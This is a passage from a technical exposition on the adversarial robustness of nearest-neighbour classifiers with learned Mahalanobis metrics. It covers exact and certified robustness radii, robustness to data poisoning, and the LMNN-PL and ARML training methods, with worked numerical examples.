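$$\varepsilon_l=\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \delta^\top M(x_l-x_j)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big[d_M^2(x_i,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j)\big]\ \text{ for every same-class } x_j .$$

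The constraints are linear in $\delta$ because the term $\delta^\top M\delta$ cancels, as it did for a single triplet. Minimising the length is equivalent to minimising its square, so this is a convex quadratic programme, which a solver can finish in polynomial time. Solving one such programme for each impostor and taking the smallest answer gives the radius of the whole classifier:

$$\varepsilon^*=\min_l\ \varepsilon_l .$$

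No constraint mentions the other impostors. If one of them ends up nearer still than $x_l$, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives the wrong label anyway.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, introduced this computation for Euclidean distance, and Wang and colleagues extended it to Mahalanobis distances in 2020. The problem's tractability is somewhat surprising, because the corresponding problem is NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees and for neural networks. The obvious geometric method for nearest neighbours is also impractical. It would construct the Voronoi diagram, which divides the input space into one cell per stored point, and measure the distance from $x_i$ to the closest cell of the wrong class. The building time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a digit image has 784. The quadratic programmes measure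 the distance to each cell without constructing the diagram.

In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues correct a claim by Sitawarin and Wagner that the best perturbation lies on the straight line from the input to some stored point of another class. In the four-triplet example, before the extra same-class point is added, moving straight towards (−1.5, 0) takes a step of 0.42 to change the predicted class, but a step of 0.35 in a slightly different direction is enough. On 100 correctly classified images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, an attack along one such line needed an average perturbation of 1.85, while the smallest perturbations that worked averaged 1.49.

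### Skipping most of the programmes

A polynomial-time computation can still be slow. MNIST has 60,000 training images of ten digits, so each test image has about 54,000 impostors and each programme has about 6,000 constraints. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one programme of that size. At that speed, solving one programme for each impostor would take about twelve days per test image.

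Most of the programmes turn out to be unnecessary, because the single-triplet formula already gives a lower bound on each answer. If $\rho_{jl}$ is the formula's value for the pair $(x_j,x_l)$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\ \ge\ \max_j\,[\rho_{jl}]_+ .$$

The algorithm sorts the impostors by distance from $x_i$, solves the programme for the nearest one, and keeps the answer as the best so far. For each later impostor, it computes the bound and skips the programme if the bound is at least the best answer so far. In the example with one same-class point, the nearest impostor is (−1.5, 0), with an answer of 0.35. The bound for (0.2, 2) is 0.51, so the algorithm skips its programme. With the second same-class point stored, the first answer is 1.00 and the bound for the other impostor is 0.89, so the algorithm has to solve both programmes.

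On MNIST, this test left an average of 2.5 programmes to solve out of 54,000. Without the sorting step, it left 25. The bound needs only a few same-class points, and Wang and colleagues used eight. Any subset gives a valid bound, because dropping points from the maximum cannot raise it.

Each remaining programme has a dual problem with one non-negative multiplier per same-class point, and a multiplier can be positive only if that point is exactly as far from the perturbed input as $x_l$ is. In a sample of 100 MNIST programmes, about 50 of some 7,600 multipliers were positive. A solver that starts with all multipliers at zero and changes one at a time therefore finishes quickly. In the 2019 tests, it was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers. A further test discards same-class points too far away for their constraints to matter. With all these speed-ups, the exact calculation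 for the 100 test images took about three minutes.

In the dual, any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on $\varepsilon_l$, and allowing only one of them to be positive gives the single-triplet formula. Using this bound alone, without solving any programme, Wang and colleagues certified an average radius of 1.37 on MNIST, 8% below the exact 1.49. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, the average was 1.07 against an exact 1.13. With one neighbour, the sharp corners that could make the bound very loose therefore seem to be uncommon in these data.

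### More than one neighbour

A classifier that takes a vote among $k$ neighbours is harder to analyse. Let $k$ be odd, so that a majority is $s=(k+1)/2$ votes. With two classes, an attacker needs $s$ impostors among the $k$ nearest stored points, which leaves room for up to $s-1$ same-class points. The exact method must therefore try every set of $s$ impostors with every set of $s-1$ same-class points that the attacker can ignore. For each combination, a quadratic programme finds the shortest perturbation that brings every chosen impostor nearer than every remaining same-class point.

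The number of combinations grows exponentially with $k$. With 54,000 impostors and 6,000 same-class points, there are about nine trillion for $k=3$ and about $10^{42}$ for $k=11$. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) divides the input space into convex cells, one for each possible set of $k$ neighbours. For $n$ stored points, there are $\binom nk$ cells, each with $k(n-k)$ constraints. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) describes a search that expands outwards from the input through these cells. The search is slow, but it finds the exact distance if it runs to the end and gives lower and upper bounds if stopped early.

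A much better exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in order to explain predictions by finding the closest input that would receive a different label. Under Euclidean distance, their exact method takes time $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$. They also prove the problem W[1]-hard in $k$. Under a widely believed assumption of complexity theory, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed power of $n$. Euclidean distance is a special case of Mahalanobis distance, so the problem is at least as hard for learned Mahalanobis metrics in general.

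Wang and colleagues therefore settle for a lower bound. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \underset{l}{s\text{-th smallest}}\ \ \underset{j}{s\text{-th largest}}\ \ \rho_{jl}.$$

For each impostor, we find the $s$-th largest value of $\rho_{jl}$ over all same-class points. We then take the $s$-th smallest of these values across the impostors. When $k=1$, $s=1$, so this is the smallest of the column maxima, as in the table above.

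For the proof, suppose that a perturbation brings $s$ impostors into the $k$ nearest points. Each impostor must then be at least as near as every same-class point outside some set of $s-1$. Even if those $s-1$ points have the largest $\rho_{jl}$ for that impostor, the perturbation must be at least as long as the $s$-th largest value. It must meet this requirement for $s$ different impostors. Even if the attacker picks the $s$ impostors with the smallest requirements, the largest of these is the $s$-th smallest overall, so the perturbation must be at least that long.

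For the four stored points in the table, setting $k=3$ gives $s=2$. The second-largest values in the two columns are 0.51 and 0.35, and the second smallest of these is 0.51. The exact radius is 0.52, achieved by a step to (−0.08, 0.51). There, (0, −1) and both impostors are equally far away, and the attacker ignores (−0.5, 0), which had raised the radius to 0.89 with a single neighbour. Voting lowers the radius in this small data set because one well-placed same-class point can no longer determine the label.

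The bound requires evaluating the formula once for each pair of a same-class point and an impostor, which means $O(N^2)$ evaluations for $N$ stored points, whatever the value of $k$. For an MNIST image, that is about 320 million pairs. Leaving out same-class points saves time and can only lower the bound, but leaving out impostors is not safe, since a missing one might be the easiest to reach.

The bound can be much smaller than the true radius, for three reasons. First, it treats the constraints one at a time, as in the corner example. Second, it lets the attacker ignore a different set of $s-1$ same-class points for each impostor, although a real attack must use the same set for all of them. Third, with more than two classes, it counts every wrong-class neighbour as a vote for the same rival, even if the wrong votes are split and the right label still wins.

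These losses become serious as $k$ grows. In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues compared the Euclidean bound with their own attack on images of the digits 0 and 8. With one neighbour, the average certified radius was 2.27 and the average perturbation found by the attack was 2.49. With nine neighbours, the figures were 2.18 and 3.79. They call both bounds tight, which is fair for one neighbour but hard to accept for nine, where the average perturbation is more than 70% larger than the average certified radius.

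For LMNN on digits with a single neighbour, the error of 64.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is exact. With 11 neighbours, Wang and colleagues report a similar certified robust error of 66.9%, but their attack produced an error of only 12.1%. That attack used only the predicted labels, so a stronger one might produce a much higher error. The true error of the 11-neighbour classifier lies between those two figures, and the exact result for one neighbour does not show where.

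In theory, using more neighbours should help in regions where the same input can carry either label. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that if $k$ stays fixed while the data set grows, the robust radius in these regions shrinks to zero. Roughly, this is because a large enough sample will contain $k$ points with the wrong label arbitrarily close to any input there. If $k$ grows fast enough with the sample, the classifier's robustness can instead approach that of the best possible classifier.

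### Other ways to measure the perturbation

Everything so far has measured perturbations by their ℓ2 length. Changing the norm changes the objective of each programme but leaves the constraints alone. For an adversary who may alter every coordinate by up to $r$, the problem for one impostor becomes

$$\min_{\delta,\,r}\ r\quad\text{such that}\quad -r\le\delta_p\le r\ \text{ for every coordinate } p,$$

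together with the same linear constraints as before. This is a linear programme. The single-triplet values again have the ℓ1 norm of $M(x_l-x_j)$ in place of its Euclidean length. Theorem 1 holds with these values in place of $\rho_{jl}$, since its proof uses only the fact that a perturbation has to reach each boundary. In the example with four stored points and one neighbour, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.70, smaller than the ℓ2 radius of 0.89. An adversary who may change both coordinates by 0.70 can move $x_i$ a distance of 0.99.

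On MNIST with Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classification, Wang and colleagues found an exact error of 27.1% when every pixel could change by up to 0.1, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8. But an adversary limited to an ℓ2 length of 2.5 caused an error of 94.5% in the 2020 experiments, because it could concentrate the change in the few pixels that matter most. A radius in one norm is therefore a poor guide to a radius in another when there are hundreds of dimensions.

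The norm that measures the perturbation can be chosen separately from the distance that selects the neighbours. With one neighbour, finding the nearest input with a different label remains easy under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, as long as a Mahalanobis distance still selects the neighbour. If the classifier selects the neighbour by ℓ1 distance instead, the boundary between two stored points is no longer flat, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-complete.

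The same method handles ellipsoidal perturbations, whose size is $\sqrt{\delta^\top A_0\delta}$. Factoring $A_0=AA^\top$ and working with $u=A^\top\delta$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball and leaves the constraints linear. The choice of $A_0$ can change which impostor requires the smallest perturbation. Suppose changes to the second feature count double in the example with four stored points, so that $A_0$ is diag(1, 4). The impostor at (0.2, 2) needs a mostly vertical step, so the perturbation it requires grows from 0.89 to 1.55. The one at (−1.5, 0) still requires 1.00 and now determines the radius.

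High-dimensional data often go through principal component analysis (PCA) before metric learning. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. Yang and colleagues reduced MNIST from 784 dimensions to 141 in this way, and recordings of spoken letters from 617 to 170, keeping 95% of the variance in both cases. An adversary still perturbs the original data, so the radius has to refer to them. If a matrix $D$ performs the reduction and $M$ is the metric learned afterwards, the combined distance is a Mahalanobis distance on the original data with matrix $D^\top MD$. The adversarial margin becomes

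$$\rho_{jl}=\frac{d_M^2(Dx_i,Dx_l)-d_M^2(Dx_i,Dx_j)}{2\,\|D^\top M(Dx_l-Dx_j)\|_2}.$$

In standard PCA the rows of $D$ are perpendicular and have length one, so $D^\top$ preserves lengths and the formula gives the same number as a calculation in the reduced space. The two numbers differ if the reduction also rescales its components, or if the perturbation is ellipsoidal.

The same substitution works for any linear preprocessing, such as dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but not for the common step of scaling each example to unit length, which is nonlinear. Yang and colleagues standardised the features and then applied this scaling on their 13 smaller data sets. The adversarial margins for those data sets are in units of the processed features, and no single factor converts them into units of the raw measurements.

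### What the attacker may change

These radii hold whatever the attacker knows, including the metric and every stored point. They assume only that the perturbation to the test input is no larger than the radius, and that $M$, the stored points and their labels stay fixed. The second assumption is substantial for a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the training data remain part of the classifier after training. If an attacker can insert one mislabelled copy of $x_i$ among the stored points, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has no positive radius at $x_i$ under any metric.

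Voting gives some protection against such data poisoning. Suppose that the winning label has $v_a$ votes among the $k$ neighbours and the runner-up has $v_b$. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that the prediction survives any modification, addition or removal of up to

$$\Big\lceil\frac{v_a-v_b}{2}\Big\rceil-1$$

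training examples, or occasionally one more, depending on how the classifier breaks ties. A unanimous vote among 11 neighbours tolerates five poisoned examples, and a single neighbour tolerates none. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) speeds up a related check by working with the number of examples removed from each class, so that it need not go through every possible set of removed examples. If its quick test succeeds, the prediction is certainly robust, and if the test fails, the question stays open.

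Neither result covers an attacker who also perturbs the test input, but the proof of Theorem 1 extends to this case. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker may replace up to $t$ stored points, with $t<s$. At worst, the replacements supply $t$ of the $s$ impostors needed and remove the $t$ most protective same-class points. Each impostor then contributes its $(s+t)$-th largest value over same-class points, and the radius is at least the $(s-t)$-th smallest of these contributions. For 11 neighbours and two replacements, the bound is the fourth smallest of the eighth-largest values.

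All of these poisoning guarantees assume the distance function is fixed in advance. That is reasonable for Euclidean distance, or for a feature extractor trained on other data. But if the metric is learned from the poisoned examples, a few altered triplets could change $M$ and with it the distances between all the clean points. A poisoning guarantee for a learned metric would therefore also need a limit on how much the altered examples can change $M$.

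## How does a loss that penalises nearby adversarial points work?

The adversarial margin $\rho$ is an explicit function of $M$, so a training algorithm can differentiate it and adjust the metric to increase it. Two groups published methods that do this in 2020. Yang and colleagues added a penalty on small adversarial margins to LMNN. Wang and colleagues dropped the distance margin and trained on adversarial margins alone.

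### The perturbation loss

Yang and colleagues call their penalty the perturbation loss. It has one setting, a target $\tau$ for the adversarial margin, in the units of the input space. For a triplet with distance margin $f=d_M^2(x_i,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j)$, the loss is

$$\ell_P=\begin{cases}[\tau^2-\rho^2]_+ & \text{if } f>0,\\[2pt] \tau^2 & \text{if } f\le 0.\end{cases}$$

When $x_j$ is nearer than $x_l$, the triplet is satisfied and the loss is a hinge. It falls from $\tau^2$ to zero as the adversarial margin $\rho$ grows from zero to $\tau$, and stays at zero for larger margins. Since $\rho=f/(2\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2)$, a triplet reaches the target margin $\tau$ when $f$ is at least $2\tau\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2$. Unlike LMNN's fixed margin of 1, this threshold differs between triplets and grows in proportion to $M$, so scaling up the metric does not help to meet it.

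When $x_l$ is at least as near as $x_j$, the triplet is violated and the loss is the constant $\tau^2$. The hinge is not used here because $\rho^2$ contains the square of $f$. A triplet with $f=-5$ would have the same hinge loss as one with $f=5$, so training could lower the loss by making a wrong triplet more wrong. The constant prevents this and matches the hinge at $f=0$, so the loss has no jump there.

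The perturbation loss is constant for a violated triplet, so its gradient is zero and it cannot correct the violation. LMNN's push term must do this instead. For a violated triplet, the push term equals $1-f$, which falls steadily as $x_l$ moves away relative to $x_j$. Once $f$ is positive, the perturbation loss also starts to contribute a gradient.

However, the loss pushes only weakly on the smallest margins, because the slope of $\tau^2-\rho^2$ with respect to $\rho$ is $-2\rho$, which is close to zero there and steepest just below the target $\tau$. Yang and colleagues introduced $\tau$ to direct training towards hard points near the class boundary. The cut-off excludes the easy points, but among the rest, the most fragile get the least help from this term. A small example in the 2020 preprint, with ten points per class drawn from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, fits this pattern.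 Adding the loss greatly enlarged the adversarial margins of points whose neighbours shared their class, but those of points close to the other class grew less. Some margins already large under LMNN shrank, which the loss permits as long as they stay above $\tau$.

### Adding it to LMNN

The combined method is LMNN-PL (the preprint calls it LMNN-CR, for "certified robustness"). Let $S$ be the set of pairs of a point and a target neighbour, and $R$ the set of triplets. LMNN-PL minimises

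$$J=\frac{1-\mu}{|S|}\sum_{S} d_M^2(x_i,x_j)+\frac{\mu}{|R|}\sum_{R}[1-f]_+ +\frac{\lambda}{|R|}\sum_{R}\ell_P$$

over positive semidefinite matrices $M$. The first two terms are LMNN's pull and push terms, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the perturbation loss.

The triplet from the earlier table, $x_i=(0,0)$, $x_j=(0,-1)$ and $x_l=(0.2,2)$, shows how the extra term can change which metric has the lower loss. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.4$, the numbers are:

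| $M$ | Adversarial margin | Pull and push terms | $\ell_P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diag(1, 1) | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0 |
| diag(100, 0.01) | 0.101 | 0.005 | 0.150 |

Without the perturbation loss, the fragile metric diag(100, 0.01) has by far the lower total loss, but the Euclidean metric's total is lower for any $\lambda$ above 3.3.

### What the gradient does to the metric

Write $X_{ij}=(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top$, define $X_{il}$ and $X_{jl}$ in the same way, and let $Q=\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2^2$. For a satisfied triplet below the target, Yang and colleagues derive

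$$\frac{\partial \ell_P}{\partial M}=\frac{f}{2Q}\,(X_{ij}-X_{il})+\frac{f^2}{4Q^2}\,(MX_{jl}+X_{jl}M).$$

In practice they add $10^{-10}$ to $Q$ to avoid dividing by zero.

The part with $X_{ij}-X_{il}$ comes from the numerator of $\rho^2$. It has the same direction as the gradient of LMNN's push term, but its weight is $f/2Q$ instead of 1, and it keeps acting after $f$ has passed 1, where the push term stops. The part with $X_{jl}$ comes from the denominator and reduces how much $M$ stretches the difference between $x_l$ and $x_j$. Yang and colleagues write that this part "controls the scale of $M$" and describe the whole term as a data-dependent regulariser.

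That statement needs a check, because $\rho$ does not change when $M$ is multiplied by a positive number. If the added constant is zero, the perturbation loss doesn't change either, so it cannot favour a small $M$ over a large one. The gradient formula should show the same thing. The rate at which the loss changes as $M$ grows in proportion is the trace of the gradient multiplied by $M$. For the numerator part,

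$$\frac{f}{2Q}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(X_{ij}-X_{il})M\big]=\frac{f}{2Q}\big[d_M^2(x_i,x_j)-d_M^2(x_i,x_l)\big]=-\frac{f^2}{2Q},$$

and for the denominator part,

$$\frac{f^2}{4Q^2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(MX_{jl}+X_{jl}M)M\big]=\frac{f^2}{4Q^2}\cdot 2Q=+\frac{f^2}{2Q}.$$

The denominator part on its own shrinks $M$, as Yang and colleagues say, but the numerator part enlarges it at exactly the same rate. Together they change only the relative weights $M$ gives to different directions.

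In the example, at $M$ = diag(100, 0.01), the derivative of the loss is 0.0000015 with respect to the first diagonal entry and −0.0151 with respect to the second. A gradient step therefore raises the weight of the second feature and barely changes the weight of the first, which rotates the boundary away from $x_i$. Multiplying each derivative by its entry of $M$ gives 0.000151 and −0.000151, which sum to zero.

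The size of $M$ depends on the LMNN terms. In the example, the adversarial margin is 0.506 for every multiple $cI$ of the identity. The pull and push terms add up to $0.5c+0.5[1-3.04c]_+$, which is lowest at $c\approx0.33$, where the distance margin is 1.

The perturbation loss does not depend on the scale of $M$. When Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero on MNIST and kept the other settings, training returned a zero matrix. For small $M$, every push hinge is active, and the LMNN terms add up to $\mu$, plus the average squared distance to the target neighbours, minus $\mu$ times the average squared distance to the impostors. If $\mu$ is small enough, this sum is lowest at $M=0$. Adding the perturbation loss cannot change that, since the total still falls as $M$ shrinks with its shape fixed. Something else must have kept the learned matrix away from zero when $\lambda$ was positive, possibly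 the added constant, which starts to reduce the computed margins once $Q$ is close to $10^{-10}$, or the finite step size and the stopping rule. Shrinking $M$ does not affect the predictions, because $M$ and a tiny multiple of $M$ select the same neighbours.

### Training and settings

Training starts with $M$ equal to the identity, so the initial distance is Euclidean. Each iteration takes a gradient step,

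$$M\ \leftarrow\ M-\gamma\left(\frac{\partial J_{\mathrm{LMNN}}}{\partial M}+\lambda\frac{\partial J_P}{\partial M}\right),$$

where $J_{\mathrm{LMNN}}$ is the sum of the pull and push terms and $J_P$ is the average of $\ell_P$. The result may have negative eigenvalues, so the algorithm computes its eigendecomposition and replaces them with zero. The step size $\gamma$ starts at 1, grows by 1% when the loss falls and halves when the loss rises. Training stops when the relative change in the loss drops below $10^{-7}$, or after 1,000 iterations. On 2,000 MNIST images it took 391 seconds, compared with 370 for LMNN.

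The algorithm is not guaranteed to reach even a local minimum, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the switch between the two cases of the loss. LMNN-PL also loses LMNN's guarantee of a global minimum, because the perturbation loss is scale-invariant but not constant, and so cannot be convex in $M$. To see why, suppose it were convex, and take two positive definite matrices $A$ and $B$. By scale invariance, the loss at $A+tB$ equals the loss at $A/t+B$, which approaches the loss at $B$ as $t$ grows. A convex function of $t$ that levels off in this way can never have risen, so the loss at $B$ would be no higher than at $A$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ shows that the two would be equal, so the loss would have to be constant. On MNIST, the test accuracy rose, oscillated for a while and settled after about 500 iterations.

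Yang and colleagues chose the three settings by drawing 50 random combinations and keeping the one with the best accuracy in cross-validation or on a separate validation set. They drew $\mu$ between 0.1 and 0.9. They drew $\tau$ between zero and the 90th percentile of the adversarial margins under Euclidean distance, to avoid needlessly large targets. This limit also keeps most targets achievable, since a learned metric can only rotate each boundary about its midpoint. They drew $\lambda$ between zero and $4/\tau^2$. Since $\ell_P$ never exceeds $\tau^2$, the weighted term is at most 4, which is comparable to the LMNN terms.

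Accuracy on MNIST depended most on $\tau$. If $\tau$ is very small, most triplets exceed it before training begins, so the term has almost no effect. The selection rule picks the $\tau$ that works best on unperturbed data, which is a weakness if the goal is robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this value may be too small to withstand strong noise.

### Two simulated data sets

The two simulated data sets from the earlier section, on which LMNN reduced the average adversarial margin, show what the extra term changes. In the two-feature data, where only the vertical feature has a gap between the classes, LMNN and LMNN-PL learned

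$$M_{\mathrm{LMNN}}=\begin{pmatrix}10.2&3.5\\3.5&7.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\mathrm{PL}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.1&0.6\\0.6&3.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

LMNN-PL reverses LMNN's preference and gives more weight to the feature with the gap. Its matrix is smaller, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence of control over the scale, but the smaller size does not increase the adversarial margin. The average margin was 0.15 for LMNN, 0.16 for LMNN-PL and 0.17 for Euclidean distance, and test accuracy was the same for all three. These differences in margin are too small to support a strong conclusion.

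The effect is much larger in the collinear data, where the third feature is almost exactly the sum of the other two. LMNN-PL reached an average adversarial margin of 0.70, against 0.05 for LMNN and 0.83 for the Euclidean distance. Its matrix is symmetric, so the entries on and above the diagonal are enough to describe it:

$$M_{\mathrm{PL}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.45&-0.08\\&0.45&-0.06\\&&0.85\end{pmatrix}.$$

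In the direction (1, 1, −1), which points out of the plane of the data, LMNN multiplies squared lengths by about 60, while LMNN-PL multiplies them by 0.98. The LMNN-PL matrix maps the difference between the class means, (0.9, 0.9, 1.8), to (0.67, 0.70, 1.40), which has nearly the same direction. So for a pair of points that differ like the two means, the worst perturbation now runs from one class towards the other instead of out of the plane. The matrix also gives almost no weight to the direction (1, −1, 0), in which both classes vary widely but their means do not differ.

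LMNN-PL classified 96.0% of the test points correctly, against 95.5% for LMNN. On both data sets, it recovered some or most of the margin that LMNN had lost but did not exceed the Euclidean average. Training does little to raise the margin further, because the loss is zero for every triplet above $\tau$ and the LMNN terms still favour a metric that separates the training classes by the unit margin.

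### Other triplet methods

The perturbation loss needs only a Mahalanobis distance and triplets, so it can be added to other methods. Sparse compositional metric learning, for example, builds $M=\sum_k w_k b_kb_k^\top$ from a fixed list of directions $b_k$ and learns only the non-negative weights $w_k$, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. Yang and colleagues add the perturbation loss to this method unchanged and use the chain rule to compute its gradient with respect to the weights.

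They also add it to ProxyNCA++, which compares each example with a few learned proxies per class. The nearest proxy of the right class replaces $x_j$, and the nearest proxy of another class replaces $x_l$. A violated triplet now has the loss $\tau^2+\rho^2$ instead of the constant $\tau^2$. This loss grows as the point moves deeper into the wrong side, so its gradient helps to correct the mistake. With stored examples, the boundary has to pass through a fixed midpoint, but training can move the proxies, and the midpoint moves with them. Yang and colleagues alternate between updating the metric and the proxies, and fix the proxies after 200 iterations to keep training stable.

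### Adversarially robust metric learning

Wang and colleagues start from the smallest harmful perturbation of the whole classifier. Their method, adversarially robust metric learning (ARML), has the ideal objective

$$\min_{G}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\varepsilon^*_{-i}(x_i,y_i;M)\big),\qquad M=G^\top G,$$

where $\varepsilon^*_{-i}$ is the smallest harmful perturbation of $x_i$ when the classifier stores every training point except $x_i$. If $x_i$ stayed in the store, it would be its own nearest neighbour, and a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier would get every training point right under any metric. The function $\ell$ must not increase with the radius. Wang and colleagues list a hinge $[1-\varepsilon]_+$, an exponential, a logistic loss and the plain negative $-\varepsilon$, and use the last in their experiments. Writing $M$ as $G^\top G$ keeps it positive semidefinite without any truncation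 of eigenvalues.

This objective is impractical to train on. Computing $\varepsilon^*$ for a vote among several neighbours takes exponential time, and even with one neighbour the solver returns a number and not a formula to differentiate. Wang and colleagues therefore substitute the lower bound from their Theorem 1, which consists of single-triplet values $\rho_{jl}$ and so has a gradient. Evaluating the bound at every training point is still slow, because it involves every pair of a same-class point and an impostor. The version they actually train replaces it with a single sampled triplet per point:

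1. Set $G$ and $M$ to the identity matrix.
2. For each training point $x_i$, find the ten nearest points of its own class and the ten nearest points of other classes under the current $M$. Draw one from each group as $x_j$ and $x_l$.
3. Average $-\rho$ over these triplets and compute the gradient with respect to $G$, treating the choice of neighbours as fixed.
4. Update $G$ with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, recompute $M=G^\top G$, and return to step 2.

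They trained for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and used the same settings on all six data sets. In tests on two of them, changing the number of near neighbours to sample from had little effect on the results. On USPS, which has 7,291 scanned digits for training, 100 iterations took 146 seconds on a CPU, compared with 66 seconds for LMNN. On a GPU, they took 11 seconds.

The $\rho$ in step 3 is signed, so it is negative when $x_l$ is nearer than $x_j$, and the gradient then pushes it up towards zero and beyond. ARML can therefore correct violated triplets without LMNN's push term. It also has no pull term, and its objective does not depend on the size of $M$.

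A randomly sampled triplet can overstate or understate the certified radius. In the earlier example with two same-class points and two impostors, Theorem 1 gives a radius of 0.89 for one neighbour, while the four single-triplet values range from 0.35 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues accept this mismatch because they want a metric that works on new points, not an exact radius for the training points.

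Using $-\varepsilon$ as the loss is more questionable, because an extra tenth of margin lowers the loss by the same amount at every point, however safe the point already is. Suppose a step raises one point's margin from 1.0 to 1.3 and lowers another's from 0.1 to −0.1. The average margin rises, but the second point is now misclassified. The method limits such trade-offs because each $\rho$ is at most the distance from $x_i$ to the midpoint of its two neighbours, and sampling near neighbours keeps that distance fairly short. The exponential loss, or a hinge loss with a suitable cut-off, would give more weight to small margins.

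### Comparing the two methods

The main differences in training are:

| | LMNN-PL | ARML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | LMNN loss plus a penalty on adversarial margins below $\tau$ | average signed adversarial margin, with no target |
| Violated triplets | only the LMNN terms correct them | the margin itself has a useful gradient |
| Same-class points | 3 target neighbours, fixed | 1 of the nearest 10, redrawn at each step |
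| Impostors | nearest 10, fixed | 1 of the nearest 10, redrawn at each step |
| Distance that selects them | Euclidean | current learned distance |
| Settings | tuned for each data set | the same for all data sets |

The choice of neighbours matters because a learned metric can bring a distant impostor close. ARML can sample that impostor at the next step, while LMNN-PL leaves it out if it was not among the ten nearest before training.

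This also limits what a low perturbation loss proves. Suppose $\ell_P$ were zero for a training point $x_i$ with all three of its target neighbours and every impostor in the training set. All those adversarial margins would be at least $\tau$, and Theorem 1 would certify a radius of at least $\tau$ around $x_i$ for classifiers with one, three or five neighbours. If the loss covers only ten impostors per point, the proof fails, because one of the others might be easier to reach. Yang and colleagues describe their margin as a certification, but it is exact only for the triplet it is computed for.

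ARML's certificates come from running the calculations of the previous section after training, not from the objective itself. Those calculations accept any matrix $M$, so they would work equally well on a metric from LMNN-PL.

### Why a general regulariser is less precise

A regulariser is a penalty on $M$ itself, usually meant to prevent overfitting. Yang and colleagues compare three regularisers with the perturbation loss. The spectral norm penalises the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. The log-determinant divergence penalises departures from the identity matrix, which pulls the metric towards Euclidean distance. The capped trace norm favours low-rank matrices.

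All three regularisers depend only on the eigenvalues of $M$, which do not indicate which features the metric stretches. In the running example, diag(100, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 100) have the same eigenvalues, so each regulariser penalises them equally. Yet the adversarial margin is 0.10 under diag(100, 0.01) and 0.50 under diag(0.01, 100), almost the maximum for this triplet. With $\tau=0.4$, the perturbation loss is 0.150 for the fragile metric and zero for the robust one.

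A penalty that draws $M$ towards the identity can still help because it discourages the extreme stretching that makes LMNN fragile, but it restricts harmless stretching to the same degree. Yang and colleagues also test the two kinds of penalty together, combining the capped trace norm and the perturbation loss with the triplet loss.

Later work has not always kept the margin in the input space. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, learns a metric that varies from place to place and includes a robustness term based on the relative margin

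$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{miss}}-d_{\mathrm{hit}}}{d_{\mathrm{miss}}+d_{\mathrm{hit}}},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{hit}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{miss}}$ are the learned distances to the nearest point of the same class and of another class. The term is a hinge with a target of 0.2. Like $\rho$, the ratio ignores the overall scale of the metric, but it measures both distances in the feature space. In the running example it is 0.34 under the Euclidean metric and 0.91 under diag(100, 0.01), so the fragile metric looks better, and both exceed the target. Touza does prove that a prediction is stable if $2\kappa\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $d_{\mathrm{miss}}-d_{\mathrm{hit}}$, where $\kappa$ bounds how fast the learned distances can change with the input. The robustness term does not include $\kappa$, which depends on limits placed on the metric's parameters. In tests with noisy inputs, a simpler metric with one fixed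 weight per feature did better.

### Generating hard examples

Another family of methods adds difficult artificial examples to the training data. The word "adversarial" in their names refers to the contest between generating examples and learning to separate them. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Metric Learning*, wanted better accuracy on ambiguous test pairs that the training set does not represent well. Their method has two stages:

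- The confusion stage creates an artificial pair near each training pair, which the current metric should judge wrongly.
- The distinguishment stage fits $M$ to the real and artificial pairs together, with the original labels.

In the confusion stage, $\beta$ weights a penalty on the distance between the artificial points and the originals. This controls how far the search can go but does not fix a radius in the input space. For two points of different classes, the published solution moves them towards each other until their separation is $\beta/(2+\beta)$ of the original. With $\beta=1$, two points 3 units apart each move by 1, and two points 0.3 apart each move by 0.1, so the perturbation is largest for pairs that start far apart. LMNN-PL and ARML instead measure how far $x_i$ must move before $x_l$ is as near to it as $x_j$ is.

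The same solution has an unexpected effect on same-class pairs. Chen and colleagues intend to move these points apart, and a survey, *Spectral, Probabilistic, and Deep Metric Learning* (2022), describes the aim in the same way. But their formula multiplies the separation along each eigenvector of $M$ by

$$\frac{\beta m^2}{2+\beta m^2},$$

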